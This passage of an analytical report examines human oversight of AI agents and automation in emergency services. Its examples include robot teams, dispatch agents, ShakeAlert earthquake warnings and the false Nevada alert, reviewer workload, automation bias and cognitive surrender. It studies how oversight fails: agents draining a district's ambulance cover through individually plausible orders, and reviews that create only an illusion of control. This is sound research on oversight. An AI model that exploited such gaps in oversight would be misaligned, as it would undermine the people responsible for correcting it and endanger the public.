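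These soldiers seem to have wanted fewer requests and more information. The researchers concluded that the next design should limit communication, and that better prior control would be one way to do this. Deciding in advance gives people longer to think about a moral problem, but they know less about the circumstances than they would on the spot, when they may have no time to think. The researchers usually advise making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and using control during the mission for late adjustments.

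A sample of eight can show that an objection exists, but not how common it is. If one soldier in five held the opposite view, a random group of eight would include none of them about 17 per cent of the time. The researchers invited these eight, did not report how many made the remark about approvals, and did not compare one form of control with another. They also mostly recorded how much control the soldiers felt they had. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish this feeling from whether the team's behaviour matched the soldiers' values, and from *moral ability*, which means having the expertise, time and awareness to decide well.

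*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) describes a robot that searches a burning building and makes routine decisions itself. It estimates whether a situation is morally sensitive from features such as the number of victims, how long the fire has burned and the risk of collapse. If so, the robot explains the situation and passes the decision to a firefighter, who can also take over any other decision at any time. Rotterdam's fire department already uses robots to explore buildings and put out fires, but firefighters mostly steer such robots by remote control.

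This division of work depends on the robot recognising moral decisions. It might treat the choice between two rooms as navigation, although a child may be in one of them. In such a case, Verhagen and colleagues count a *hit* if the firefighter notices and takes over, and a *miss* if not. When the decision is routine, taking over counts as a *false alarm* and leaving it to the robot as a *correct rejection*. Hits and misses matter most for control, because when a team has many misses, the person on the loop is not controlling the important decisions.

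To find out how to measure control in such teams, Verhagen and colleagues held a focus group with five experts. They concluded that researchers can measure part of the tracing condition through people's awareness of the situation and their performance. They also concluded that good outcomes alone are not enough, because the amount of control depends on the reasons behind those outcomes. They proposed simulations in which people answer questions during and after the task, followed by interviews.

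They then studied how much autonomy the agent should have and what it should explain. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) recommends raising human involvement and explaining potential consequences. The dissertation *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) reports that people preferred more involvement to greater agent autonomy, and that they took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained a decision's possible consequences.

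This appears to contradict the soldiers' view, but the two groups were probably judging different things. The soldiers objected to approving many of a robot's activities, while Verhagen studied morally sensitive situations. People may well want to make the few decisions that could lead to a death and be glad to leave the rest to the machine. A triage experiment cited by Longo is consistent with this. People stayed more engaged, and complied better with ethical rules, when the AI gave advice or handled only the patients they assigned to it than when it did all the triage. These findings don't show how many such decisions one person in a dispatch centre can handle in an hour.

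### Are the conditions too vague to test?

Liu and Xu find no universally accepted definition of meaningful human control and report that the United States has criticised the idea as subjective and ambiguous. A law requiring it would leave agencies to guess what to do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They ask how a designer should identify the relevant person, and whether software would have to recognise moral reasoning.

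Tracking and tracing become somewhat less vague once someone has named the reasons the agent should respond to. Because tracking concerns what would happen if a reason changed, a dispatch centre could replay an old call with one detail altered and see whether the agent's choice changes when it should. To test tracing, the centre could ask the medical director to predict what the agent will do in 20 difficult calls, then run the calls and compare the results. A director who often guessed wrong would not have the understanding that tracing requires.

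These tests have no agreed pass mark, and they cannot determine which reasons the agent ought to track. A county has to decide for itself how much slower the response in town may become to protect a distant village. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare meaningful human control to safety, which also began as a broad aim and gradually acquired standards, training programmes and safety officers. The comparison is fair, but it implies that the concept is not yet ready to be a legal requirement by itself.

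### The idealised operator and response-ability

Longo objects instead that the dominant ethical frameworks, including Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, equate responsibility with control and assume an operator who can always intervene deliberately and with full awareness of the situation. Someone supervising a swarm in the middle of the night cannot always do this.

Longo starts from what the philosopher Maureen Sie calls the "traffic-participation view" of moral agency. A competent driver does not consciously control every movement, but generally notices what matters, responds as a driver should and can answer for it afterwards. He calls the same capacity in an operator *response-ability*, which means staying perceptually and morally attuned to the situation. A display designed for it would show operators their current role and evidence against the swarm's own classification. The log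 would record what they could have known at the time as well as what they approved. Reviewers would then distinguish between an operator who was overloaded, one who broke a rule and one who reasonably disagreed with the rule.

In the heat-signature search, an operator who could see which streets the sensors covered poorly would have a reason to look there, and a reviewer could later tell whether that information had been on the screen.

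The objection is less convincing as a criticism of the original account. Tracing allows a designer to be the one with the necessary understanding, and the fire door has no operator at all. Longo's point applies better to agencies that put one person in front of a screen and call that control. He keeps tracking and tracing in his own report, and wants people and institutions to control the mission's purpose, its boundaries and the morally important classifications. Response-ability works best as an addition to these conditions, because an operator might notice that the drones have passed over a collapsed house, and care about it, yet have no means of sending them back. Response-ability is also at least as hard to measure as control, and Longo presents his design advice as working hypotheses.

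### Overseeing an agent before it acts

Baum and colleagues argue that when an agent makes a long series of small decisions, checking every one defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing the overall pattern may reveal harm too late. They propose moving most of the human work away from the moment of action by adding *anticipatory oversight*, in which a person sets conditions before the agent acts, inspects what it did and then revises the conditions.

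The central document is a *normative agenda*, which sets out an agent's purpose, authorisation boundaries, considerations and escalation triggers. For a dispatch agent, the purpose might be to get suitable help to every caller, with threats to life first. The authorisation boundaries might let it send ambulances but not recall one that has reached a patient. The considerations would include cover for outlying districts and rest for crews. The escalation triggers would be the conditions under which it must call a person, such as when it cannot establish an address or when waits in one district begin to lengthen.

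That last trigger addresses a problem that a dispatcher approving orders one at a time would probably miss. Baum and colleagues describe an AI secretary that declines meetings for a busy researcher. It has a good reason each time, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, whom the researcher is committed to supporting. A dispatch agent could likewise keep diverting a village's ambulance to slightly more urgent calls in town. Each order would look right to the dispatcher, and only somebody who compared a month of orders with the agenda would see that the village had lost its cover.

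For this to work, the agenda must preserve the reasons behind its rules, people must be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda, and changes must take effect quickly and reliably. Baum and colleagues hold that the organisation should postpone deployment if the technology cannot meet these requirements.

They also acknowledge that the agendas and inspection reports they propose can create an illusion of control. A county might review its agent every month, file the minutes and change nothing. They argue that the framework cannot prevent such a pretence but makes it easier to detect. For instance, an auditor could check whether the last revision of the agenda changed what the agent does.

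Emergency services would face two further difficulties. First, an ambulance service cannot undo a death it discovers at the monthly inspection, whereas the researcher can apologise to her students and offer them new times. The service would have to do much of its learning beforehand, on simulated or recorded calls, as San Diego did with its telephone assistant. Second, Baum and colleagues limit their analysis of responsibility to one human principal, and say that extending it to institutions or to several principals needs further work. A county agent that serves police, fire and ambulance has several principals, all of them institutions. The three services could agree on a single agenda, much as agencies do under a unified command, but they would also have to agree on who may change it during an incident.

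## When decisions come faster than people can review them

Agreeing on an agenda beforehand matters most when nobody will have time to correct the agent afterwards. Decisions then come at *machine speed*, too fast for people to review each one before it takes effect. This creates at least three problems: an action may be over before a person can stop it (latency), there may be more actions than the staff can read (volume), and actions that each look right may do harm together (interaction). Hiring more dispatchers may help an agency cope with the volume but still leave the other two problems.

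### The intervention window

The *intervention window* is the time between the moment a person could first notice an action and the moment nobody can undo it any more. A person can stop the action only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ intervention window.

Suppose an agent reroutes an ambulance to a new call, and the crew can turn back for 90 seconds, until it passes a motorway junction. The dispatcher takes 15 seconds to notice the change, 30 to see the reason for it, 15 to decide that it is wrong and 15 to reach the crew by radio. That makes 75 seconds, so she succeeds with 15 to spare. Now suppose that an agent has to send a public alert within three seconds of detecting a hazard. If training and a better display halved every step, the dispatcher would still need more than 37 seconds. (All these figures are illustrative.)

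Requiring her approval would not remove the limit. The emergency continues while the agent waits, and an alert that arrives after the danger is useless. The agency has more choices in the ambulance case. It could have the agent tell the dispatcher about a new route before it tells the crew, or have it prefer routes that keep the crew's options open for longer.

According to Khaleej Times' *People make the call* (2026), Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the National Operations Center of the United Arab Emirates' emergency authority, also told a panel in May 2026 that response teams often had only ninety seconds to act during missile and drone threats. He said they had to watch several systems at once and make sure they missed no missile, and that people still made the decision. The panel also heard of operators who delayed an interception because there were civilians below.

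By Al Dhaheri's account, 90 seconds can be enough for people to weigh something important, but he gave no figures for how often the teams ran out of time or chose wrongly. His teams were also watching for an attack, so they presumably spent little of that time noticing it. A dispatcher talking to another caller could lose half of the 90 seconds before she looks at the screen.

### Earthquake warnings that nobody approves

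Earthquake early warning is a public service in which machines already act without human approval. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates for California, Oregon and Washington, is automation rather than an AI agent, but it too must act faster than people can review its decisions.

An earthquake sends out fast P-waves, which rarely cause damage, and slower S-waves, which often do. As the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) explains, sensors near the epicentre detect the P-waves and send their data to processing centres. Software there estimates the earthquake's location and size and the areas that the stronger shaking may reach. Phone apps and the government's wireless alert system then send out the warning, which can arrive before the S-waves because electronic signals travel much faster than seismic ones.

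Scientists and emergency managers work out most public warnings together, but for earthquakes "real-time human oversight of alert issuance is impossible", according to *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019). When a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024, the ShakeAlert system produced its first estimate 15 seconds after the earthquake began (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026, *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*). The longest warnings people could have had before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds, depending on the place. A ten-second check by a seismologist would have used up all of a 5-second warning and almost a fifth of a 55-second one.

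An average warning time can hide how little time some people have. When an earthquake struck near Marmara Ereglisi in Turkey in 2025, Google's Android phones warned about 36 million people in time, with a median warning of 56 seconds, according to *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026). Istanbul had only about five seconds, while people further away, in Izmir, had more than 70. The people nearest an earthquake usually have the least time and face the most danger, so designers should use those people's warning time to decide whether a person can check an alert before it goes out.

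Warnings can arrive too late even when no person checks them first. The Congressional Research Service reports that earthquake alerts sent through the government's wireless system often reached phones after the shaking had started, partly because technical faults delayed some by more than five seconds.

### Choosing which errors to accept

Since nobody can approve an alert, people control the system mainly through its thresholds. Californians receive a wireless alert when the estimated magnitude is at least 5.0 and they can expect at least light shaking, while MyShake app users receive alerts from magnitude 4.5. According to *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the operators set the 4.5 threshold below the level at which damage is likely, in case the system underestimates an earthquake. The system underestimated a magnitude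 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, which it first put at 5.6.

A low threshold produces more unnecessary alerts, so the right level depends on the cost of an unnecessary alert. *Quantifying the Value of Real-time Geodetic Constraints for Earthquake Early Warning* (2019) compares users by a ratio *r*, the cost of the damage divided by the cost of acting to avoid it. If acting prevents all the damage, it lowers the average cost whenever the probability of damage exceeds 1/*r*. A factory where a shutdown costs half as much as the damage (*r* = 2) should wait for a probability above 50 per cent. Someone who only has to get under a desk may have an *r* of 10 or more, and should act when the probability is above 10 per cent. The paper also counts stopping trains and lifts as low-cost actions.

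Better algorithms would not remove the choice between missed and false alerts. Minson and colleagues imagined a system that knows an earthquake's final size and position the moment it begins. They tested it on simulated catalogues of millions of California earthquakes, in which the actual shaking at each site varied around the predicted value by a factor of about two, as it does in real records. The system sent an alert when it expected shaking above the user's chosen level. For very strong shaking, in a catalogue with earthquakes spread at random across the state, 63 per cent of all missed, correct and false alerts were missed, 25 per cent were correct and the rest were false. Small earthquakes are so much more common than large ones that the few which shake a site unexpectedly hard outnumber the large ones that the system catches. Minson and colleagues conclude that users who can tolerate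 false alerts should ask for a warning at shaking far below the level that causes damage.

*A statistical approach to crowdsourced smartphone-based earthquake early warning systems* (2015) instead gives priority to limiting false alarms, because people might otherwise leave a network that depends on their phones. The system's designers can set an acceptable rate, such as one false alarm a year, and derive the detection threshold from it, but a higher threshold delays detection of real earthquakes.

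Neither choice is purely technical. In June 2026, ShakeAlert at first overestimated a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, and phones sounded alerts in Reno, Nevada, more than 180 miles away. Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered (Palma, 2026, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*). Someone woken by three unnecessary alerts might disagree. People can settle such a disagreement before the next earthquake, but not during it. If those who set the alert thresholds understand their effects, the system may well satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions with nobody in the loop.

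### Trains that slow down by themselves

Some organisations let earthquake warnings control machinery directly. At BART, the rail network of the San Francisco Bay Area, a server receives shaking data every second from more than a hundred seismic stations. BART's *Earthquake Safety* explains that when the calculated intensity exceeds level IV (light shaking), the server signals the trains to slow down. A train running at 70 miles an hour takes about 20 seconds to slow to 27. BART can get up to 50 seconds' warning of a distant earthquake. It gets none for an earthquake centred within the BART region, but the automatic signal still saves the time a person would need to react.

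People take over once the urgent part is finished. Staff hold most trains for at least five minutes in case a larger earthquake follows, while the control centre checks the intensity, alarms and damage reports. Drivers then move at reduced speed and inspect the track by eye, and the control centre decides when normal service resumes. BART also tests the system every quarter with a simulated earthquake during passenger service.

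The machine has a narrow role in this arrangement. Slowing a train needlessly delays passengers by a few minutes, while failing to slow one could derail it, so the automatic action has a high *r*. Restarting is the opposite case, because waiting another few minutes does little harm, but a train that sets off over a broken rail may kill people. Metrolink, a commuter railway in southern California, uses ShakeAlert in a similar way. Cal OES's *ShakeAlert Case Study* (2022) reports that Metrolink chose the shaking thresholds for its automatic responses by analysing its own needs.

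### The Nevada alert of December 2025

Just after eight in the morning on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert sent out a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert sounded on phones as far away as San Francisco.

ShakeAlert needs data from at least four sensors before it sends an alert, its chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, said in FOX 10 Phoenix's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). On the morning of the false Nevada alert, it had data from five. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), a preliminary analysis from January, traced three of the false readings to faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth sensor had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient in this case".

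A rule that requires four witnesses protects against error only if the witnesses are independent. Here three of the five had the same faulty link, so the system had much less confirmation than the number of witnesses suggested. A designer of dispatch agents could make the same mistake by having three agents check one another while they all read the same wrong vehicle list.

USGS has staff on watch around the clock, but they checked the data after the alert had gone out, too late to stop it. They found that the alert was false and removed the event from the agency's website. Anyone who had already taken cover had to learn about the correction some other way.

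Afterwards the operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations while they investigated, according to *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025). In January USGS was still working on changes to how the software recognises false triggers. It wanted to keep detection just as fast and did not propose adding human approval. In March 2026 its automated detection system again listed several California earthquakes that had not happened, according to *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (SFist, 2026). Their listed magnitudes of 3.2 to 3.8 were too low for a public alert, and phones did not receive one. It is unclear whether these errors were related to the December malfunction. Nevada's sensors feed ShakeAlert because people in California can feel earthquakes that start across the border. The laboratory that runs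 them is also working with USGS on a plan to extend the warnings to Nevada, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Nevada Seismological Laboratory and US Geological Survey planning ShakeAlert earthquake warning program*.

Sending earthquake alerts without human review still seems right. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, called the Nevada alert the first "through and through" false one in KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*, and MyShake counted more than 170 real alerts since 2019. A reviewer might have stopped the false alert but would have delayed all the real ones. Most of the real alerts probably came before light shaking, when a delay would have done little harm. The case for skipping review therefore depends on a few severe earthquakes, in which a few seconds might let thousands of people take cover.

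### More proposals than anyone can read

A dispatch agent may leave plenty of time to review each proposal and still overwhelm the reviewer. The load on each reviewer is

proposals per minute × minutes per review ÷ number of reviewers.

At a load of 1, everybody is busy all the time. Above 1, either a backlog grows or people spend less time on each review. Suppose that during a storm an agent makes 12 proposals a minute and each takes 20 seconds, or a third of a minute, to review. That is four minutes of reviewing for every minute that passes, so it takes four reviewers. A single reviewer who wants to keep up has five seconds for each proposal. If she insists on taking 20 seconds, she finishes three a minute while nine more pile up. After ten minutes 90 proposals are waiting, and the newest will not reach her for half an hour. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

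Four reviewers would not be enough, because proposals do not arrive evenly. In a standard queueing model, where proposals arrive at random and review times vary widely around 20 seconds, the queue for four reviewers would keep growing in the long run. With five reviewers, the average proposal would wait about 11 seconds before anyone opened it, and with six, about three seconds. This wait uses up part of the intervention window, so having too few reviewers can leave people without enough time to stop an action.

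At the May 2026 panel, Warren Anthony Chin asked how command centres should respond to AI systems that generate alerts faster than people can process them. Al Dhaheri answered that they should filter risks, automate low-level responses and show people a clear set of decisions. This would reduce the load. If a filter passed on only one proposal in four, one reviewer could almost manage the storm. But the filter would determine what happens to the other three, which the reviewer would never see. She would control those only as far as somebody had checked the filter.

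The agency could instead ask her to review a random quarter of the proposals. She would learn how often the agent goes wrong, which a filter might hide, but she would usually see a particular bad order too late to stop it.

### Ambulances that leave one by one

A district can also lose its cover within minutes, long before a monthly inspection would reveal it. Suppose a northern district has three ambulances. Within ten minutes, the agent receives three calls from the town just south of it. Each time, a northern ambulance can arrive in six minutes and one of the town's own in eight, so the agent sends the northern one. All three orders are correct by the usual measure. Then a man in the north collapses. An ambulance at the local station could have reached him in five minutes, but the nearest free one is now 16 minutes away. Each of the first three patients gained two minutes, and he lost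 11. Had the agent used one of the town's ambulances for the third call, that patient would have waited two minutes longer and the man in the north 11 minutes less. (This example is invented, like its numbers.)

Adding reviewers might make this worse. If four dispatchers share the orders, three of them might each approve sending one ambulance out of the northern district, and none would see that the district was emptying. One person watching a map of the remaining ambulance cover would have a better chance of noticing, because the map changes more slowly than the list of orders and takes less time to read.

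Agents can also interact with one another. An agency might use a second agent to move idle ambulances into districts that are short of them. This agent sends an ambulance north, but the dispatch agent turns it round because it is now the nearest free vehicle to a call in the town. The second agent then takes another ambulance from the next district, so the gap in cover moves across the county even though both agents are following their instructions.

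Human dispatchers can empty a district too. But they presumably do it more slowly, and someone in the room may mention it.

A pre-authorised limit, such as requiring the agent to ask before it takes a district's last ambulance, would have kept one vehicle in the north until a dispatcher decided. But on a bad night, every district might be down to its last ambulance within a few minutes. The agent would then refer all the hardest decisions to the dispatcher at once, so fixing the interaction problem would again leave the dispatcher with more decisions than they could review in time.

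### The argument from speed to autonomy

People who want agents to act in emergencies without waiting for anyone often argue from speed. Although each of their premises is true in some emergencies, the argument requires all three to be true in the same one: events develop faster than people can respond, delay leads to deaths, and the agent is accurate enough.

In *AI and Human-Machine Teaming in Civil Emergencies*, Gustavo Scotti di Uccio, who heads a Belgian security-engineering firm, makes a strong case that events outrun people, writing that crises escalate "at machine speed" while responders depend on human reaction times. But his examples are slower than that, with wildfires and flash floods escalating within minutes and infrastructure failures spreading within hours. A person can approve an evacuation order in that time if the information is ready. He also places the bottleneck in observing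 an event and making sense of it, which an agent could speed up without deciding anything. He wants emergency managers to stay on the loop with final authority over decisions that affect life and safety, a milder conclusion than the argument from speed would suggest.

It is hard to deny that delay can cost lives, but the delay that approval adds may be a small part of the total. Take a call in which a call-taker spends 60 seconds on questions, a dispatcher spends 20 on approving the agent's choice, the crew needs 60 to get moving and the drive takes seven minutes. Approval accounts for 20 of 560 seconds, or less than 4 per cent. If the agent sometimes sends the wrong ambulance and this costs ten minutes, a reviewer who catches every such mistake saves more time than she uses as soon as the agent makes more than one in 30 calls. If she catches only half of them, the break-even point is one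 in 15. (These numbers are again illustrative, and a real service would have to measure its own.)

This objection holds only while approval takes 20 seconds. In the storm, with 90 proposals waiting, approval takes half an hour, and an agent that acted alone would save far more time than its mistakes would lose. An average also gives every delay the same weight, but 20 seconds may matter a great deal to a patient who is not breathing and hardly at all to one with a broken wrist. An agency could reasonably let the agent send help to the first patient without approval but require it for the second, provided the agent can tell the two apart.

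Whether an agent is accurate enough depends on how much harm its errors do and how many decisions it makes. At 12 decisions a minute, an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time makes about seven mistakes an hour. ShakeAlert at least has a measured record. Lux, Smith and colleagues found that 94 of the 95 events it rated at magnitude 4.5 or higher between October 2019 and September 2023 were real earthquakes, though it located some of them poorly. Marty, in *CEEWS*, counts 106 true alerts, three false and eight missed in California up to August 2024, and the three false ones were also real earthquakes that the system had located poorly. ShakeAlert makes one kind of judgment, which can soon be checked against how the ground moved, whereas a dispatch agent makes many kinds, and nobody learns what would have happened if it had sent a different ambulance. Even a good score for single orders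 would not show whether the agent had left the north without cover.

An agent's accuracy should also be compared with that of the people it would replace. Ben Kite, a former director of British defence intelligence, told the panel in May that failures in a crisis rarely come from a lack of information and that pressure makes human biases stronger. This favours the agent, at least where there is evidence that it does better. Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador to the UAE, warned that if the metrics are wrong, everything can look fine on the screen while the response heads in the wrong direction.

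Even if all the premises hold, the agent should not necessarily make the whole decision. The seriousness of a decision matters less than whether a person has time to improve it and how much harm an uncorrected mistake would cause. Al Dhaheri would automate low-level responses and leave decisions with serious consequences to people, but an earthquake alert to five million phones is hardly low-level, and no person could send it in time.

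Agencies can often divide a decision this way, as BART does when it automates braking and leaves the restart to people. A dispatch agent could alert the nearest crew immediately, and the crew could get into its vehicle while the dispatcher checks whether it is the right one to send. If the crew needs 60 seconds to get moving, a 20-second check does not delay help to the patient. The check may still miss a wrong choice, because dispatchers who have time to review a proposal do not necessarily use that time well.

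## What human approval achieves under time pressure

A dispatcher who must approve an agent's proposals improves the response only if she rejects enough of the bad ones without rejecting too many good ones. Suppose the agent is wrong in a share *e* of its proposals, and the dispatcher rejects a share *c* of the wrong proposals and a share *f* of the right ones. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and she replaces every bad proposal she rejects with a good one, her review reduces errors only when

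*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Take 1,000 proposals from an agent that is wrong once in a hundred. A dispatcher who catches half of the ten wrong proposals prevents five errors. If she also turns down one in a hundred of the right ones, she adds about ten. The service would have done better without her, although she judged 98.5 per cent of the proposals correctly. (The numbers are illustrative.)

Approval can fail because people accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, and experiments have found both. Rejecting correct advice matters more as agents improve, because reviewers have fewer wrong proposals to catch.

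### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and sets four conditions that a person must meet to do this effectively. She needs *causal power*, meaning that she can do something that would make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She needs *epistemic access*, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is imminent and which action would reduce it. She needs *self-control*, so that she can choose any course open to her and follow it through. She also needs *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

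According to Sterz and colleagues, time pressure weakens a person's understanding of the situation and their causal power over it. Someone with only a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn enough to judge it. In extreme cases, they also lose causal power, for example if they have only a split second to override an output and cannot press the button in time. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that makes no real difference, such as a stop button that does not work. A cancel button for an ambulance that can no longer turn round would be another example.

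They do not count time pressure as a threat to self-control or intentions. In their view, a worker who hits a factory robot's stop button by reflex, milliseconds before the robot would have injured somebody, has still made a decision. But exhaustion on a busy night can weaken a reviewer's knowledge, self-control and intentions. A duty to file a report after each override may discourage her from overriding at all. Her roles may also conflict, for instance if her service judges her by how quickly she clears calls and also expects her to look for the agent's mistakes.

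*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops to propose making the reviewer's job more motivating and satisfying, so that she is more likely to want to do it well. This partial remedy would do little for a reviewer who has no real choice. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw drones without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one. An inquiry might still blame such a person because her name is on the approval, making her what Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*.

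### People who follow a machine that is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues say it is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational for people to attend to other tasks. After a long time without bad consequences, this can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". The habit can persist even when the error is in plain view. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that almost 30 per cent of people in an experiment at Volvo Cars let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road.

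Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment on automation bias in which researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and, for some volunteers, made it enter the wrong room and drive in circles first. While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although half had seen it lose its way minutes earlier.

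In smaller trials with the other volunteers, the researchers made the robot fail more seriously. People began to question it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists some of the researchers' own alternative explanations. The volunteers may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. If so, they might behave differently in a real fire. But a new dispatcher might also go along with an agent because she believes her employer expects it, so the result could still be relevant to her even if these explanations are right.

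Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people consulting AI in a chat window, as most people now do. They call it *cognitive surrender* when someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition or deliberation. They distinguish this from *cognitive offloading*, where a person hands a task to a tool but keeps thinking, as with a calculator. They also treat cognitive surrender as broader than automation bias, because a person who surrenders stops reasoning about the problem altogether.

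Their first experiment had 359 participants and used seven puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

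People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. The chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong. A service therefore cannot judge how well its dispatchers check an agent by asking how confident they are.

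These participants rejected 20.2 per cent of the wrong advice and 7.3 per cent of the right advice. By the inequality above, their review would have reduced errors only if the chatbot was wrong more than about 27 per cent of the time. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one. No sensible dispatch centre would buy an agent that was wrong so often. The figure does not transfer to dispatch, because the puzzles were meant to mislead and experienced dispatchers know their work better than most people know trick questions. But the calculation shows that a weak check reduces errors only when the agent performs badly.

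A second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure. Roughly half had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no limit. Without the chatbot, people solved 32.6 per cent of puzzles with the limit and 46.9 per cent without it. The limit did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice. They accepted it 72.3 per cent of the time with the limit and 74.6 per cent without. They accepted correct advice less often under the limit, 67.4 per cent of the time compared with 80.3 per cent, but the limit had no statistically reliable effect on how well they told correct advice from wrong. Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong when time ran out, so some people may have seen correct advice but failed to enter it in time.

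The evidence is mixed. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people relied more on an AI's suggestions when they had little time to look at the problem first, and were better at judging them when they had enough time afterwards. A time limit may therefore cause different problems depending on whether it applies before or after the suggestion appears. A dispatcher who has listened to a call for a minute before the suggestion appears is better placed to judge it than one who gets the call and the suggestion together, even if each has ten seconds to approve it.

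It is also unclear whether calling an agent a teammate makes surrender more likely. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it plausible that presenting AI as a competent collaborator has this effect, but notes that Shaw and Nave did not test it.

In another result from 2026, people given AI advice became less willing to admit that they did not know. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on the questions people asked, so that relying on it could not count as sensible delegation. Accuracy was 27 per cent without the AI and 9 per cent with it, and the willingness to admit ignorance fell from 44 per cent to 3 per cent. An emergency service should worry about the fall in admitted ignorance at least as much as the fall in accuracy. A dispatcher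 who realises that she does not know can ask a supervisor or question the caller again, but she is unlikely to do either if the agent has already supplied an answer.

### Dispatchers who ignored alerts that were right

A trial in Copenhagen found the opposite problem. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that listened to emergency calls between September 2018 and December 2019. Each second, it estimated the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a threshold, a computer randomly decided whether to show the dispatcher an alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

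The main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1 per cent) when the software showed its alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups they took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, about 20 seconds longer than the software. If the dispatchers in the alert group had accepted every alert, they would have recognised 22 more arrests and reacted sooner to the others.

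This does not prove that the alerts were useless. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial around a difference of ten percentage points, but a gain that large was impossible. The trial counted only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 per cent of those. A rough calculation from the counts is compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven, which would have eliminated most of the misses.

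The dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alerts, because about 82 per cent of those in the alert group were false. The software was fairly accurate, but cardiac arrests are rare. About 6.6 in every 1,000 calls involved an arrest, and the software detected 85 per cent of these, or between five and six. It also wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of the other calls, which produced about 26 false alerts. Dispatchers across the centre saw only about five alerts a day in total, so each would have had little chance to learn when to trust the software more. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the software also didn't explain its predictions. A dispatcher who disagreed with a prediction could only go back to the caller.

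But an alert that is usually wrong can still be worth following. In about two thirds of the false alerts, the dispatcher sent a full cardiac-arrest response anyway. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that accepting every alert in both groups would have meant 54 more recognised arrests and 1,519 more full responses, an increase of 2.7 per cent in ambulances sent with lights and sirens. That is about 28 unnecessary responses for each additional arrest recognised. Many services might accept that ratio on a quiet day, though perhaps not when few ambulances are left. The medical director should decide this in advance, because a dispatcher cannot work it out with a frightened caller on the line.

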